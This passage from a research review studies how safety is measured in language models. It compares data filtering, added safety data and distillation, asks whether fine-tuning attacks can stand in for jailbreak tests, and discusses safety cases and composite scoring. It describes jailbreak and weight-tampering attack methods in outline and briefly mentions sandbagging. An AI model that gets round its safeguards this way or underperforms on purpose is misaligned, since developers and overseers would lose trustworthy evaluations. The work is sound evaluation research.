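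Refusals of harmless requests complicate the choice slightly. With ordinary sampling, models that began training on safety data early complied with harmless requests slightly more often. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but their answers were more helpful when they did comply.

The models differed in how much safety data they had as well as when it was introduced. The 0% model had safety data for the whole of pretraining, the 20% model for four-fifths of it and the 60% model for two-fifths. Longer exposure might explain why the 0% model did so well with SafeBeam, since it had the most training with the tag. But it can't explain why the models with later starts did better under ordinary sampling, since they had less of the data. The researchers repeated the random sampling five times, which gives some indication of the noise in the answers but doesn't show whether a second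 round of pretraining would rank the models in the same order.

### Does filtering remove knowledge but not tendencies?

Filtering made hazardous biology knowledge hard to restore, but Sam and colleagues' model with filtering alone had the least safe base-model result of the four. Maini and colleagues also found that filtering alone could increase harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can durably remove knowledge because a precise fact comes from a small number of documents, and a model not trained on them has no other source for it. They suggest that a propensity, such as trying to comply with a harmful request, doesn't depend on precise facts, so removing harmful documents doesn't prevent it.

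To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models with 1.7 billion parameters, one with ordinary pretraining and one pretrained on text filtered for toxic and harmful material. They attacked both with prompts and with fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples, which took 1,218 steps. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on average, and it was substantially more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. Here too, the choice of outcome changes which model looks safer. The filtered model looks worse for a hosted release and marginally better for an open one.

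This is what the hypothesis predicts, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to test it properly. The biology models were four times larger, had no instruction tuning and faced a longer attack. One experiment counted correct answers to biology questions, while the other had GPT-4o grade both whether the model complied and how correct and specific its answer was, which mixes propensity with knowledge. If filtering had made the model more ignorant, that grading should have made it look safer, so its poor result is probably real. The researchers warn against assuming that results for such small models hold for large ones. A better test would filter one model's data for both hazardous facts and harmful conduct and then measure knowledge and compliance separately before and after the same attack.

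A simpler explanation is that filtering leaves a model in its default state. By default, a model can't explain how to culture a pathogen, so leaving out the documents that describe it keeps the model safe. But a model trained to continue text will comply with requests by default, and it declines only if training teaches it to, which filtering can't do. On this view, adding examples of refusal should work where removing harmful text fails. The explanation fits toxic language less well, because a model also has to learn that from its training data.

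### Whether added safety lasts

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the benefit of adding safety data survives later fine-tuning. It compares SafeLM, which Maini and colleagues pretrained on rewritten pages and refusal dialogues, with SmolLM2, a conventionally pretrained model of the same size. Both models received the same safety post-training before the comparison.

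They also tried to copy SafeLM's safety into SmolLM2 by distillation, in which one model (the teacher) trains another (the student). In the method that worked best, the student wrote its own answers to prompts from the safety data. At each token, the teacher calculated its own probabilities for the student's most likely next tokens, and training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This corrected the student on its own mistakes. In another version, the student learned from the teacher's answers.

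The table shows the average share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer on four standard tests, before and after one round of fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. General ability is the average score on four unrelated tests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
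| SmolLM2, corrected by SafeLM on its own answers | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
| SmolLM2, trained on SafeLM's answers | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2, corrected by a conventionally pretrained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the student trained on SafeLM's answers looked about eight times safer than plain SmolLM2. After fine-tuning, it was slightly less safe. A developer who tested only the finished models would have seen all five give harmful answers less than 3% of the time, and could not have told which would stay safe after fine-tuning.

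The comparison between SafeLM and plain SmolLM2 is seriously flawed because SafeLM is a much weaker model. It scored 26.6% on a broad test of academic knowledge, where guessing gives 25%, while SmolLM2 scored 49.6%. We therefore can't attribute the whole gap in harmful answers to the safety data. The student corrected on its own answers is better evidence because it matched SmolLM2 in general ability but gave harmful answers about a third as often after fine-tuning. The control with a conventionally pretrained teacher did no better than plain SmolLM2, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit.

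Distillation into larger models from another family helped less, but the ranking reversed again. With Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary safety post-training gave 0.55% harmful answers before the mathematics training and 18.74% after it. The student corrected by SafeLM gave 1.70% before and 11.57% after.

So a propensity can survive benign fine-tuning if pretraining adds good examples. This rules out the idea that nothing done in pretraining can make a propensity last. It is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' narrower hypothesis, which concerns filtering, because SafeLM's training did much more than filter. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that the benefit of invented documents about well-behaved AI survived training on unrelated material.

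Fine-tuning on harmful data is a harder test. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and compliant answers, then tested the models on 500 harmful questions from the same source, which proved harder for them than the four standard tests. After training on mathematics alone, plain SmolLM2 gave harmful answers to 38.4% of the questions and the distilled student to 21.4%. With 10% harmful data, the figures were 57.4% and 51.0%, and from 20% upwards the two did about equally badly. SafeLM did better, giving harmful answers to 23.2% of the questions at a 20% share of harmful data and 40.8% at 40%. But the latter figure is close to SmolLM2's rate after training on mathematics alone, and someone attacking an open model would have no reason to stop at a 40% share.

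Comparing this with the biology results suggests that propensities from pretraining protect mostly against accidents, while missing knowledge also protects against attackers for a while. The evidence for that contrast is still thin, because nobody in these studies trained SafeLM on purely harmful text for anything close to 10,000 steps.

The distilled student and plain SmolLM2 began as the same base model, so any measurement taken before post-training would have given them the same score. Yet they differed by nine percentage points after benign fine-tuning. If developers start using this kind of distillation, a base-model score will predict how well safety lasts only when comparing distilled models with each other or undistilled models with each other.

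Shang and colleagues tried the same method on hazardous knowledge. The teacher was one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, and the student was Zephyr-7B, an open model that had learned the biology in pretraining. They used the questions with hidden options to compare the student with a copy of Zephyr that had gone through a standard unlearning method.

| Model | Biology score before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on mathematics |
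|---|---|---|
| Filtered teacher | 24.6% | 25.2% |
| Zephyr after standard unlearning | 28.1% | 36.3% |
| Zephyr after distillation | 31.3% | 32.0% |

Unlearning looked safer than distillation before the fine-tuning and less safe after it, although neither model was trained on biology in between. Zephyr had been trained on the hazardous material, yet the distilled model's score stayed low and hardly changed. This matters for the hypothesis because keeping documents out of pretraining may not be the only way to produce a lasting lack of hazardous knowledge. Shang and colleagues fine-tuned only on mathematics, so they would need to repeat the experiment with O'Brien and colleagues' biology papers to find out whether distillation removed the knowledge or only hid it better than unlearning did.

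## Can a fine-tuning test stand in for a jailbreak test?

A fine-tuning test can stand in for a jailbreak test if the model passes, but the developer can learn little about jailbreaks from a failure. The argument for substituting one for the other is that retraining is the more severe attack. If a model can't do a dangerous task even after being trained to, a jailbreak prompt is unlikely to get more out of it, so one test could cover both a hosted and an open release. Che and colleagues compare this approach to designing a building to withstand several times its normal load.

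The inequality given earlier, Y_open(m) ≥ Y_API(m), doesn't quite prove the point, because it lets the attacker use prompts as well as retraining, whereas a fine-tuning test tries only retraining. Let Y_FT(m) be the highest harm score that the fine-tuning attacks in a test reach. The substitution needs

Y_FT(m) ≥ Y_API(m),

which could be false. Testers may fine-tune the model badly, or a prompt may supply something that the training didn't, as when O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biology questions from a passage in the prompt. Only experiments can show how often the inequality holds.

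### Arguments that a model is too weak to be dangerous

Developers already rely on this reasoning in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes an "inability argument", which claims that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if anyone could download it and remove every restriction. The developer lists ways the model could cause the catastrophe and designs harmless proxy tasks that any model capable of those things could also do. The developer then fine-tunes the model on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it can't cause the catastrophe in those ways either, assuming fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it.

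In a control argument, by contrast, the developer accepts that the model might be dangerous and relies on restrictions such as monitoring. This works only while the developer keeps the weights secure. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example that requires assuming that nobody will steal the weights or modify the system so that it can use its harmful capabilities. An inability argument needs neither assumption. The paper also groups trained refusals with true incapability, which seems a mistake because retraining removes refusals.

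This makes fine-tuning tests relevant to hosted models too, since a thief who copies the weights can do whatever the user of an open model can. Let q be the chance of a theft while the model is still worth stealing. The expected harm score is then

(1 − q) × Y_API(F(m)) + q × Y_open(m),

where F(m) is the model behind its filters. In an invented example, attackers get harmful answers to 2% of requests from the hosted system and 70% from a stolen copy. With a 5% chance of theft, the expected score is 5.4%, and theft accounts for about two-thirds of it. A thief able to break into an AI company may also be more dangerous than a typical customer, which the formula leaves out.

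Hosts that sell fine-tuning face a similar problem even if nobody steals the weights. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing tamper resistance, therefore includes fine-tuning attacks designed to get past a host's moderation, alongside open attacks on the weights.

The weakest step in an inability argument is the assumption that fine-tuning would have revealed the ability. *Safety Cases* gives several reasons it might not. For instance, the demonstrations may be too few, or the model may be able to do the task by a different method from the one demonstrated. A very advanced model might deliberately resist the training. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which covers hacking, also warns that the training may not carry over to new examples. It still regards fine-tuning as good evidence against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

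A developer can allow for these errors by showing that the model fails even much easier versions of the task. Open-weight developers probably need a wider margin than closed-API developers, because they can't withdraw the model when someone finds a better way to train or equip it.

Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. Developers mainly relied on them when *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) appeared, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that models would eventually cross the dangerous thresholds. A model that has crossed one fails the fine-tuning test by definition, so its developer needs separate evidence about what prompts can get the model to do.

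### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

The fullest test of whether a fine-tuning test can replace a jailbreak test is the experiment introduced earlier, in which Che and colleagues suppressed biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used eight suppression methods and saved eight checkpoints (copies from successive stages of training) for each. One publicly released model brought the total to 65. They also included nine existing versions of the same Llama model, eight meant to refuse harmful requests and one that complies with everything.

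All 65 models faced five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks.

| Attack | What it does |
|---|---|
| GCG and AutoPrompt | Use the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that brings out the answers |
| BEAST | Searches for such a string using the probabilities the model gives to text |
| PAIR, adapted | Has a second language model write and revise the added text |
| Handwritten prompt | Presents the questions as part of an answer key checked by experts |
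| Embedding and latent attacks | Alter the numbers that represent the prompt, at the input or at an inner layer |
| Pruning | Removes the 15% of weights that matter least |
| Benign fine-tuning | Trains the model on Wikipedia text |
| Two adversarial fine-tuning attacks | Train the model on biology papers, adjusting either all its weights or a small added set (LoRA) |

Each prompt attack had to use the same text for every question. This rules out prompts that simply push the model towards the right option on a single question, but it also leaves out attackers who write a new prompt for each question.

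Adversarial fine-tuning was by far the most effective attack. One version, a single training step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers, raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. A host that screened customers' training data for dangerous biology would have found nothing to block. Che and colleagues say 16 steps were enough to undo the best suppression methods, although some attacks in their appendix ran for 25 or 50.

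Fine-tuning tests also take less compute. GCG needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes (runs of the model on an input) to find its string. Forward passes and training steps aren't directly comparable, because a training step processes several examples at once, but the difference is large enough to make a fine-tuning test an attractive substitute for a jailbreak test.

### How often fine-tuning was the stronger attack

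The better of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues also tried a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. So Y_FT was usually a safe upper estimate of how well a prompt attack would do, but less reliable for an attack from outside the original set. The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independent trials would, because nearly all are successive checkpoints from the same eight training runs.

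Fine-tuning also matched or beat the best of the five ordinary jailbreak prompts at overcoming refusals on eight of the nine models. The exception was the model that already complied with everything. Prompts did slightly better than tampering on the original Llama model, so fine-tuning may reliably beat prompts only when there is a safeguard to undo.

The tampering attacks were a less reliable upper bound for Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. They were tested with single questions and generally weren't more successful than Cascade. A fine-tuning test can therefore underestimate a persistent human or automated attacker, at least when the test scores only the model's first reply.

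### The strongest attack is a poor predictor

An attack can give a safe upper estimate for every model without ranking the models correctly. If every model scores about 65% after fine-tuning and lower under jailbreak prompts, the fine-tuning scores don't show which model would best resist the prompts.

Che and colleagues looked for common patterns with principal component analysis. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack, in which every entry was the increase in the biology score. The analysis finds a few underlying quantities, called components, that reproduce most of the variation in the table. If λ₁ to λ₁₁ are the amounts of variation that the eleven components explain, from largest to smallest, then

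(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₁₁) = 0.89.

Three numbers per model therefore account for most of the variation in results across the eleven attacks, which suggests that testers don't need all eleven. One attack isn't enough, though, because the first component, which explains the most variation, separates the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the other nine. Scale may partly explain this separation, since attacks that cause larger increases have more influence on the analysis. Across the nine versions tested for refusals, three components explained 96% of the variation and the first didn't separate the attacks this way, but nine models are too few to settle much.

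The correlations show the same split. Che and colleagues report that embedding attacks, latent attacks, pruning and benign fine-tuning have clear positive correlations with the best prompt attack, but adversarial fine-tuning does not. The figures below come from *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the research by the company OwnYourAI. They are second-hand, so the exact values should be read with some caution, but their signs agree with the paper's text.

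| Tampering attack | Correlation with the best prompt attack | Share of comparisons with prompt attacks that it won |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack | 0.58 | 54% |
| Latent attack | 0.66 | 72% |
| Pruning | 0.87 | 20% |
| Benign fine-tuning | 0.84 | 51% |
| Better of two adversarial fine-tuning attacks | −0.16 | 98% |

Adversarial fine-tuning is the strongest attack in the experiment, but it does not predict how well jailbreaks work. The best predictor is pruning, even though it is the weakest attack. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the experiment, therefore recommends pruning as a proxy for unknown prompt attacks and fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of how vulnerable a model is.

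The likely reason is that adversarial fine-tuning restores most of the models to a similar level. The size of the increase then depends mainly on how much biology the method had suppressed, rather than how firmly. Pruning and training on Wikipedia disturb the model without teaching it any biology, so, like a prompt, they may test whether the suppression holds up under a small disturbance.

Ordinary prompt tests were still better proxies for a typical prompt attack. The five prompt attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another, and adding tampering results didn't consistently improve predictions. Tampering results helped somewhat with the strongest prompt attack. When Che and colleagues predicted its success from three other attacks, R² rose from 0.77 with prompt attacks alone to 0.82 when tampering attacks were allowed. This was a fairly demanding check, because they tested each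 prediction on a suppression method they had left out when fitting it.

### Ranking the eight suppression methods

The paper's benchmark of the eight methods can directly test whether the safest model after tampering is also the safest after prompt attacks. The table gives biology scores, with each method's rank in brackets, where 1 is the lowest score and so the safest. The last column rates fluency and helpfulness in conversation out of 10. The original Llama scored 7.8.

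| Method | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 27% (1) | 67% (7) | 1.3 |
| Circuit breaking | 28% (2) | 66% (6) | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 29% (3) | 36% (1) | 1.2 |
| Representation noising | 30% (4) | 65% (5) | 7.1 |
| PullBack & proJect | 32% (5) | 64% (3.5) | 7.8 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 34% (6) | 57% (2) | 6.8 |
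| Erasure of language memory | 38% (7) | 71% (8) | 7.6 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 39% (8) | 64% (3.5) | 7.1 |

The correlation between the two sets of ranks is about −0.16, so the ranking after tampering does not predict the ranking after prompts. With only eight methods, a rank correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.74 to differ clearly from zero, so this isn't evidence that the two rankings are opposed. But circuit breaking is six points safer than RMU against prompts, and RMU is nine points safer against tampering, so a developer choosing between them would choose differently for a closed-API release than for an open-weight release.

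The positive correlations across all 65 models don't contradict this, because they involve the gentler tampering attacks. The best tampering attack on a model is usually adversarial fine-tuning, which didn't correlate positively with prompt attacks across the 65 models either.

The correlations also depend on which checkpoints are included. The benchmark keeps the checkpoint from each method that best combined forgetting with general ability, and all eight scored between 24% and 32% before any attack. The full set includes early checkpoints that had forgotten little. No attack can restore much to those models, so their scores rise only slightly under every attack, which by itself raises the correlations. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models that had forgotten more without losing general ability, which probably reduces this effect but may not remove it.

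The correlations across all models are also calculated from increases in score, while the table shows scores after the attack. Subtracting each method's starting score changes the rank correlation from −0.16 to 0.31. Erasure of language memory accounts for some of this change, since its score started lowest and rose most under both kinds of attack. Scores after the attack are the better basis for a release decision because they measure what the model can do once attacked, which matters more to an attacker than how far the score rose.

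Gradient difference and TAR left their models barely able to hold a conversation. The weighting largely removed these two models from the correlations across all models, but they count fully in the ranking. Without them, the rank correlation becomes −0.23 for scores and falls to 0.06 for increases, so they don't explain the lack of a strong positive relationship.

### What a pass or a failure shows

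Failing a fine-tuning test is weak evidence that a hosted model can be jailbroken, because the two results can differ widely. In the table, the best tampering scores average 29 points higher than the best prompt scores. A well-guarded hosted model also has filters, which a fine-tuning test doesn't measure. A developer who rejected every hosted model that failed the test would reject many that prompts can't break, though the failure would still matter if someone stole the weights.

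A pass is more informative than a fail. OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss stayed below the company's "High" threshold in biology and hacking, and if the retraining was thorough, the same conclusion should apply to a hosted copy of the model. The developer could then put less effort into finding jailbreaks that bring out those capabilities. It would still need to test attacks that supply missing facts, and it would learn nothing from the pass about requests the model can already answer.

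However, there is little direct evidence that a pass on the fine-tuning test can be trusted. None of the six fluent models in the table came close to passing; the lowest score after tampering was 57%. Only TAR came close, but it is safe because it can hardly write a sentence, which doesn't help a developer. The case for trusting a pass therefore rests on how rarely prompts outperform fine-tuning, and on models from other experiments, such as those with filtered pretraining data.

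A pass may also apply only to the task tested. Che and colleagues also ran their models on a biology test from the UK AI Security Institute. Scores on it had a correlation of 0.64 with scores on the original test. After accounting for that correlation, they found that most tampering results on the original test predicted little about results on the institute's test. Results from pruning and benign fine-tuning were somewhat more predictive. A developer should therefore fine-tune and test on several tasks before claiming that a model lacks a whole field of knowledge.

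For base-model metrics, the weak correlation matters more than the upper estimate. Let x be the metric, y the result after fine-tuning and z the result under jailbreaks, all measured on the same models. If r_xy is the correlation between x and y, and the other correlations are named in the same way, then r_xz must lie between

r_xy r_yz − √[(1 − r_xy²)(1 − r_yz²)] and r_xy r_yz + √[(1 − r_xy²)(1 − r_yz²)].

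If a metric has a correlation of 0.8 with fine-tuning results, and fine-tuning results have a correlation of −0.16 with jailbreak results, the metric's correlation with jailbreak results could be anywhere from −0.72 to 0.46. A developer who showed that the metric predicts fine-tuning results would therefore learn almost nothing about whether it predicts jailbreak results. If the metric instead had a correlation of 0.8 with results after pruning, which have a correlation of 0.87 with jailbreak results, the range would be 0.40 to 0.99.

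Pruning might therefore be a low-compute substitute for jailbreak tests when a developer has to compare dozens of models for a hosted release. But all the models in this experiment came from one Llama model, with differences added after pretraining. Before relying on pruning, a developer would need to check that it also predicts jailbreak results for models with different pretraining data.

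## Should several outcomes be combined into one score?

Combining outcomes makes sense when a developer is choosing which model to release, but not when judging whether a base-model metric works. Choosing a model means deciding how much each kind of failure matters, and a combined score makes that decision explicit. But testing a metric against a combined score doesn't show which failures the metric predicts. Medical researchers have argued about combined outcomes for decades, and much of what they have learned also applies to models.

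### Why clinical trials combine outcomes

A composite endpoint records whether a patient has had any of several listed events. Trials of heart drugs, for instance, often count heart attacks, strokes and deaths together. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance for drug companies from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives two main reasons for combining events, one of which is that each event may be too rare for a trial of reasonable size to detect a difference. Pooling them gives researchers more events to compare.

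The other is that a composite needs only one statistical test. Researchers who test several endpoints and claim success if any of them improves are more likely to claim a false success. Under the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on a single endpoint. The chance that it appears beneficial on at least one is about 5% with two independent endpoints and about 22% with ten.

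Both reasons carry over to base-model metrics. Some failures, such as an agent falsifying records, may be too rare to use alone for comparing models. A developer who checks a useless metric against four independent outcomes has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.975⁴) of finding at least one correlation that looks significant in the hoped-for direction.

### How a composite misleads

A composite can improve even if its most important component doesn't. *Composite outcomes in randomized trials* (2003), a review by Freemantle and colleagues, covered 167 trials whose composite included death from any cause. Sixty reported a significant result for the composite but not for deaths, while only 19 reported significant results for both. The treatments in those 60 trials may still have saved lives, since a trial planned around a composite usually has too few deaths to tell. Another review, *Definition, reporting,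 and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials*, found that the abstracts of 11 out of 16 trials with a significant composite wrongly implied that the effect extended to the most important component.

*Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* (Baracaldo-Santamaría, Feliciano-Alfonso and colleagues, 2023) suggests checking whether a composite's components matter equally to patients, occur about equally often and respond similarly to treatment. In one trial it describes, 11.6% of patients on the drug rosiglitazone developed diabetes or died, compared with 26.0% of those on placebo. This composite mostly measured diabetes, which was far more common than death in the trial. The drug didn't prevent deaths, though a hasty reader could conclude from the composite that it did.

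Components can also respond differently. In another trial that Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues discuss, the blood-pressure drug losartan did better than an older drug on a composite of cardiovascular death, stroke and heart attack. Only strokes clearly fell, and heart attacks were slightly more common with losartan, though possibly by chance. Such disagreement seems common. *Composite outcome measures in high-impact critical care randomised controlled trials* found consistent effects across all components in only 43.4% of the trials that used a composite.

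A composite of model failures would have the same problem with frequency. Suppose testers count a trial as a failure if the model either complies with a jailbreak or deceives an honest user. If jailbreaks succeed 40% of the time and deception occurs 0.5% of the time, halving the deception rate would hardly change the total. The composite would mostly measure jailbreaks, even if deception did more harm.

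### Putting the most serious outcome first

Most composites of events count only the first thing that happens to each patient, so a death after a hospital stay doesn't count. To correct this, Pocock, Ariti and colleagues (2012), in *The win ratio*, proposed comparing patients in pairs, one from each treatment group. If one of them died first, the other wins. If deaths don't settle it, the patient who stayed out of hospital longer wins, and if that doesn't settle it either, the pair is a tie. Then

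win ratio = pairs won by the new treatment / pairs lost by it.

Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, use the example of the PARTNER trial, which tested a heart valve inserted through a catheter. Each group had 179 patients, so pairing every patient with each patient in the other group gives 32,041 pairs. With the new valve, 76 patients died or returned to hospital, compared with 126 on standard treatment, but counting only first events left out 61 deaths that followed a hospital stay. In the pairwise comparison, the new valve won about 58% of pairs and lost 31%, a win ratio of 1.87 (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 2.54). Wins exceeded losses by 26.8 percentage points, of which deaths accounted for 18.6.

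Ranking the outcomes doesn't help much when most pairs tie on the serious ones. In a trial of a repair for leaking heart valves, the win ratio was 1.48, but the benefit came from a symptom questionnaire filled in by patients who knew which treatment they had received. Wins exceeded losses by 14.4 points on the questionnaire but by only 0.8 points on death or valve surgery, and the treated patients did 3 points worse on hospital stays. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, also object that the ratio ignores ties. A treatment that won 2% of pairs, lost 1% and tied the rest would have a win ratio of 2. Pocock and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the difference between wins and losses.

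### Four ways to combine safety outcomes

Two of the methods Che and colleagues tested for making models forget biology show how much the form of a composite score matters. Circuit breaking scored 28% after the best prompt attack and 66% after the best tampering attack, while random misdirection (RMU) scored 34% and 57%. Lower scores are safer, so circuit breaking did better against prompt attacks and RMU did better against tampering.

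| Form of composite | What it assumes | What it can hide | Safer of the two methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | A point on one outcome is always worth the same number of points on the other | A very bad result offset by a good one | Depends on the weight |
| Worst component | The outcomes share a scale, and attackers can use whichever route works best | Any difference in the other outcomes | RMU |
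| Sequence of pass-or-fail gates | Someone can justify each limit | Later results for models that fail early | Depends on the limits |
| Separate outcomes, all required | Each outcome is indispensable, and someone can justify each limit | Nothing in the results, but the verdict ignores how far a model is from each limit | Depends on the limits |

A weighted average suits outcomes that the developer is willing to trade against each other. Circuit breaking and RMU differ considerably on both outcomes, but with equal weights they average 47% and 45.5%, so the averages alone make them look nearly interchangeable.

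Scoring each model on its worst component is right for an open release, because the attacker can choose between prompting and tampering. The tampering score was higher for all eight methods, so testers using this rule could have skipped the prompt attacks without changing any result. The same rule would be wrong for a hosted release, where customers can't tamper with the weights. It also doesn't work when the outcomes are on different scales. A 57% score on biology questions is higher than a 5% rate of deception, but the numbers alone aren't enough to judge which is worse.

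With a sequence of gates, testers measure one outcome, reject the models over the limit and run the next test only on the rest. The FDA describes a similar procedure for trials, in which researchers test endpoints in a fixed order and stop at the first one that doesn't succeed. This controls false successes without a stricter standard for each test, but endpoints late in the order may never get tested. For models, gates save money if the cheaper test comes first. But if the first gate were a 30% limit on the prompt score, RMU would fail it, and the developer would never learn that RMU resisted tampering better than circuit breaking did.

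Stopping early can also make a useful metric look weak. Suppose the first gate is the base-model metric itself, and the metric correlates at 0.7 with jailbreak results across all candidate models. If the models that pass vary only half as much on the metric, the correlation among them would be about 0.44, assuming a straight-line relationship with even scatter. A developer who wants to check a metric has to run the later tests on some models that failed the gate.

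When a developer requires a model to pass on each outcome separately, it runs every test on every model. If the limits are the same, the same models pass as with gates, but the developer has complete results. Drug trials use this approach when a treatment is worthless unless it does several things. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea.

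The drawback is that good candidates fail more often. In an FDA example, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on each of two independent endpoints, so its chance of detecting both is only 64%. If testers had an 80% chance of confirming that a safe model meets each of four limits, they would approve it only 41% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about a 95% chance on each test, which means testing more requests. Relaxing the standard of proof for each outcome would avoid the extra testing, but the FDA rejects that for trials because it weakens the evidence on outcomes that everyone has agreed are essential, and the same objection applies to models.

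The choice of limits can also determine the result without anyone noticing. If a model must score at most 35% against prompts and at most 60% after tampering, only RMU passes. If the limits are 30% and 70%, only circuit breaking passes.

### The weight at which the choice changes

Let w be the weight on prompt attacks and 1 − w the weight on tampering. The two methods have the same weighted average when

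28w + 66(1 − w) = 34w + 57(1 − w),

which gives 9(1 − w) = 6w, so w = 0.6. Above 0.6 circuit breaking is better, and below it RMU is. In general, if one model leads by d_P points against prompts and the other leads by d_T points against tampering, then

break-even weight = d_T / (d_P + d_T).

Among the six methods that left the model able to hold a conversation, one of these two has the lowest average whatever the weight. So a developer choosing among the six only needs to decide whether the weight should be above or below 0.6.

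The break-even weight is uncertain because, on a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically shift the gap between two models by about two points. The weight would be 0.73 if the true gaps were four points against prompts and eleven against tampering, but 0.47 if they were eight and seven. A developer whose weight falls between those values can't confidently say which method is better.

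Ranking the outcomes by seriousness, as the win ratio does, wouldn't avoid the choice of a weight. If the developer compared tampering scores first and used prompt scores only to break ties, the prompt scores would almost never count, because two percentages are rarely equal. To make them count, the developer would have to set a margin within which scores are treated as tied. Trials use such margins for questionnaire scores, and Pocock and colleagues describe one in which changing the margin hardly affected the result. Here the margin decides which method wins, since RMU wins on tampering with a margin of five points, but with a margin of ten the methods tie on tampering and circuit breaking wins on prompts.

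A margin of eight points creates a worse problem, because three of the eight methods then form a cycle and none of them is the safest. RMU beats circuit breaking on tampering. Circuit breaking ties with PullBack & proJect on tampering and beats it on prompts (28% against 32%). PullBack & proJect ties with RMU on tampering (64% against 57%) and beats it on prompts. A weighted average can't produce such a cycle.

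### What the weight should represent

The weight should reflect how likely each form of release is and how much harm the developer expects under it. Let p_API and p_open be the probabilities of a hosted and an open release, adding up to 1. Let y_P be a model's score against prompt attacks and y_T its score after tampering. Let L_API be the harm expected from each point of y_P in a hosted release, and L_open the harm from each point of y_T in an open one. These two figures have to cover how many attackers there are, how often they try and how much damage a success does. L_API also has to allow for the host's filters. Then

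expected harm = p_API × L_API × y_P + p_open × L_open × y_T.

Dividing by p_API L_API + p_open L_open doesn't change which model has the lower figure, and it turns the formula into a weighted average with

w = p_API L_API / (p_API L_API + p_open L_open).

Circuit breaking is therefore the better choice when p_API L_API is more than 1.5 times p_open L_open. The table shows how confident the developer would have to be in a hosted release to justify circuit breaking.

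| Harm per point in an open release, compared with a hosted one | Probability of hosted release above which circuit breaking is better |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 43% |
| The same | 60% |
| 5 times as much | 88% |
| 20 times as much | 97% |

Each point on the score probably corresponds to more harm in an open release than in a closed one, since the developer can't withdraw the weights or put filters around them. It's less clear how much more, because a popular hosted model may attract many more would-be attackers than an open model that needs expensive hardware.

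Even a developer certain of a hosted release may need a weight below 1, because someone could steal the weights. If the chance of theft is q, the weight becomes

w = (1 − q)L_API / [(1 − q)L_API + qL_open].

If the chance of theft is 5% and each point means five times as much harm after a theft, w is 0.79 and circuit breaking is still the better choice. If each point means 20 times as much harm, w falls to 0.49 and the developer should prefer RMU, even though it doesn't plan to publish anything.

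All of this assumes that harm is proportional to the score, which may be wrong. Guessing gets 25% of these questions right, so a model that scores 28% or 34% may be no help to anyone. If harm began only above 50%, the two methods would be equally safe against prompts, and RMU would be better at any weight below 1. A developer who has evidence about where a score becomes dangerous should convert scores into estimated harm before averaging.

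The formula extends to ordinary behaviour and benign fine-tuning. For each form of release r and each outcome k that arises under it, let L_rk be the harm expected from each point of the score y_k. Then

expected harm = the sum over r of p_r × [the sum over k of L_rk × y_k].

Ordinary behaviour adds to harm under both forms of release, so uncertainty about the form of release reduces its weight less. To use the formula, the developer has to estimate the harm from a deceptive agent and from a successful biology attack in the same units. Medical researchers have struggled with much easier comparisons. Pocock and colleagues say weighted composites remain rare in trials partly because people can't agree on the weights.

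### Why a single score is tempting

A developer with 40 candidate datasets may be able to afford only one full-size pretraining run. To pick a dataset, the developer needs a single ranking, which separate scores don't provide when they disagree. A developer who doesn't set a weight still makes a trade-off. Someone who chooses RMU over circuit breaking has acted as if the weight on prompts were no more than 0.6, even if they never thought about it. If the developer writes the weight down, other people can challenge it and work out what a different weight would have favoured.

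A composite with fixed weights also makes it harder to pick whichever outcome makes a preferred method look best. This works only if the developer sets the weights before seeing the results, as the FDA asks drug companies to do with their endpoints. Pocock and colleagues mention a heart trial whose investigators changed the ranking of outcomes twice while the trial was running. Anyone who knew the scores of the two biology methods could make either one win by setting the weight above or below 0.6.

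### Why a metric needs separate outcomes

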